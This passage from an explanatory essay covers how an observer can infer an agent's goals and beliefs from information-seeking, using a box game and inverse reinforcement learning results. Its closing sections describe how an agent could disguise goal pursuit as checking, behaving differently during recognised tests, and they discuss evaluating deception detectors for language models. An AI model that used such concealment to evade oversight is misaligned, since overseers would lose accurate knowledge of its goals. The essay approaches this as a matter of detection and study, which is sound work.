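When A is worth 10 points, how often the agent looks depends only on how much it likes looking. The observer can subtract that liking from the total value of looking when A is worth 6 points to get the value of the information, and then work back to the agent's belief, p. Two beliefs may fit that value, since the information is worth 2 points at both 50% and 67%, but the observer can tell them apart by which box the agent takes when it skips the window.

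### When the agent plans further ahead than the observer thinks

The last column of the table depends on the information being useless when A holds 10 points. Suppose that A holds 10 points today but will hold 6 again tomorrow, B holds the same amount on both days, and the window will be shut tomorrow. For an agent that gives B even odds and counts a point tomorrow as 0.9 of a point today, looking today is worth 1.8 points, and it should visit 69% of the time. An observer who thinks the agent cares only about today will attribute all 1.8 points to liking. One who thinks it counts tomorrow's points at half their value will attribute 0.8 points to liking.

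An experimenter can deal with this by making today the last round and telling the agent so, as in the Horizon task.

An unknown discount factor makes an agent's goal harder to infer even when the agent has no hidden use for the information. Some changes to a reward function never affect behaviour. One example is rewarding an agent for entering a place and penalising it by an equivalent amount for leaving. Computer scientists call this kind of change potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that any amount of data on one expert's behaviour can identify the expert's rewards for actions only up to such changes.

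Whether a reward for arriving at the window and a penalty for leaving it cancel out depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent is indifferent to the window and has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward function that gives 890 points for arriving and subtracts 1,000 for leaving one step later fits the agent's behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption, because the later penalty is discounted to 890. With the true factor, the penalty is discounted to 900, so each visit loses 10 points. Anyone who used this reward function with the correct factor would predict that the agent avoids the window.

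*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that, for any model in which reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. An error about how actions change the world can have the same effect. These are worst cases, and payments as lopsided as 890 against 1,000 are far-fetched. But published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would be small.

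### How wrong can the observer's model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistaken assumptions about an agent's behaviour still let an observer infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any mistake in that assumption can lead to a reward function with different best policies. If the observer assumes softmax behaviour instead, the agent can depart from the softmax formula without causing this error, as long as the action it takes most often in each situation is the best one for its goals.

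That condition covers many ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't cover a search for information that the observer thinks the agent already has. In the box game, such an observer would consider the agent's most frequent action, going to the window, to be the wrong one.

Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong value of α does not change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every reward by the same factor. This holds when the observer estimates all the rewards together. In the box game, the observer fixes the penalty for the walk at 1 point, so the estimated total depends on α. With α at 2, a 73% visit rate would imply a total of 1.5 points instead of 2.

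Even when an observer models the agent correctly, the inferred reward function may favour the wrong behaviour once actions have different effects. Skalse and Abate show this for all the standard models. The observer may still be able to partly predict what the agent will do. Bellot and colleagues derived bounds on an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments, assuming it acts on an internal model of the world.

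### If the agent may also be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the agent does roughly what is best given its beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour in the box game could therefore come from an agent that wants as many points as possible and chooses well, or from one that wants as few as possible and gets every decision backwards.

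Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help, because the backwards planner reverses its choices there too. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, at least with this pair, since reversing both the goal and the planner adds only a few words to the explanation. Two other explanations are also short. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In the other, at each moment it wants to do exactly what it is doing.

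Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complicated than these empty ones, so a strict preference for simplicity would favour the empty ones. This is less convincing, because a sensible account may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a person's. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

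McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) found a similar limit by a different approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. Their observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for a combination of goal and beliefs that would make those responses optimal. Every system has at least one such combination. If the system's behaviour involves no chance, there is also a combination that makes its actual responses the only optimal ones, because the system believes that acting differently would make success impossible. This is true of a thermostat, and would be true of an agent that always goes to the window.

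McGregor and colleagues found that alternative explanations of a system's behaviour can differ completely in character. In classical decision theory, by contrast, the numbers that represent someone's preferences can differ only in simple ways, such as scale.

In one of their examples, an observer who misunderstands an agent's goal could also misjudge its beliefs. The agent needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether it already has. If its first attempt worked, it is now in a place where action A would bring a second success. If the attempt failed, it is in a place where only action B will work. Even if the agent is 90% sure that it has succeeded, it should take B, because A can only bring a second success, which it doesn't need. An observer who doesn't know that one success is enough might conclude that the agent thinks it has probably failed.

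McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank the explanations, and they doubt that it would often be useful to explain an agent's behaviour by saying that it believes it must act that way. The theorem gives researchers a reason to justify preferring one explanation, but it doesn't require them to treat all the explanations alike.

### What ordinary assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's goals, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An observer can use such assumptions too, for example that people mostly choose what they want when the choice is easy.

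How many assumptions an observer needs is an open question. In the optimistic case described in Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for a program to start making sense of everything people have written about psychology and learn the rest from it. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for labelled examples to separate them. Armstrong argues, for instance, that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, has much the same form as a matter of taste.

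Economists often manage with a single assumption that nobody disputes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the players want to win. This let the researchers use the direction of each serve to infer how the players thought direction affected their chances. Likewise, in the box game, an observer who is sure that the agent neither likes nor dislikes the window can infer the two beliefs that fit the visit rate.

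Rawat and Rust also report that seeing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards, apart from a constant, and that watching experts who plan different distances ahead can identify their discount factors as well. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because these results assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, apart from noise, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's planner could be irrational in any way.

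Another way to infer a person's goals is to ask her to compare options instead of watching her act. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a person who sees pairs of short recordings of a robot and says which is better. She wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that if it leaves the map on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. She will therefore prefer a recording that ends with the robot at the left edge, and an observer who assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the left edge.

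Marklund and Van Roy score each recording in two parts:

```
score = rewards collected during the recording + value of the place where it ends
```

A place the person likes for itself adds to the score whenever the robot passes through it, while a place she thinks will lead somewhere good adds to the score only if the recording stops there. The observer can therefore separate her goal from her belief, even though the belief is false, by comparing recordings that stop at the left edge with ones that pass through it.

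The proof assumes that her preferences over whole futures fit some reward function, and that she judges a recording by imagining one consistent continuation. It also assumes she can see the robot's situation. To apply the method to a search for information, the observer would have to count what the robot knows as part of its situation, since the window is valuable mainly for what the robot knows when it leaves.

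### Most goals give a reason to look

Even if the observer establishes that an agent went to the window for information, this reveals little about what the agent ultimately wants. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Knowledge, like resources, is useful for many different goals.

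In the box game, an agent that wants as few points as possible from the boxes also benefits from looking. If it thinks B is equally likely to be full or empty and doesn't look, it should take B, which averages 5 points. If it looks, it can take B when B is empty and A when B is full, which averages 3. Looking therefore lowers its average by 2 points, exactly as much as it raises the average of an agent that wants as many points as possible. If both agents dislike the walk equally, both visit in 73% of rounds and differ only in which box they take afterwards.

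A search is evidence against goals that the information wouldn't serve. Suppose an observer is considering ten equally likely goals, and knowing what B holds would be worth 2 points for nine of them and nothing for the tenth. One visit lowers the probability of the tenth from 10% to 4%, but the other nine remain equally likely. More specific searches reveal more about the goal. Someone who buys a map of Britain could be going anywhere in the country, but someone who asks which platform the Leeds train leaves from is probably not going to Cardiff.

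### Pursuit disguised as checking

Many goals give an agent a reason to look, so checking is a convenient excuse. Suppose an agent knows what B holds and values the view at 2 points, but will lose access to the window if the observer finds out. Its visit rate already matches that of an agent with something to learn, but it could give itself away by taking a full B without having looked. It can avoid this by always taking A when it skips the window, though this loses it about half a point per round on average. Or it can visit every round, which leaves the observer no skipped rounds to examine.

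Raising A to 10 points would expose an agent that didn't realise it was being tested, but an agent that realised could give up the view until A went back to 6. The observer can still make pretending less worthwhile by testing often. If half of all rounds are tests, the agent must give up the view in half of them to hide its goal. Tests that look like ordinary rounds work even better, because the agent can't tell when to pretend.

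Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is to see whether it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, a learned habit is the more likely explanation.

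The owner has a fair idea of what dogs want, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both in doubt, and telling it a fact may not change what it believes. In that paper's experiments, Google's Gemini was told that it was a different model, Qwen, and it was then very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The paper concludes that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. When Gemini was given obviously fictional scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. An investigator who tells a model that a folder is empty therefore needs to check whether the model believes it or is just playing along.

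Asking the model doesn't settle this, because a model that was pretending would give a false answer. The paper suggests that agents which use tools may be easier to study than models that only chat, since their actions can contradict what they say. If an agent says it opened a folder only to check whether it was empty, and then copies a file it found there, the copying is better evidence of its goal than the explanation.
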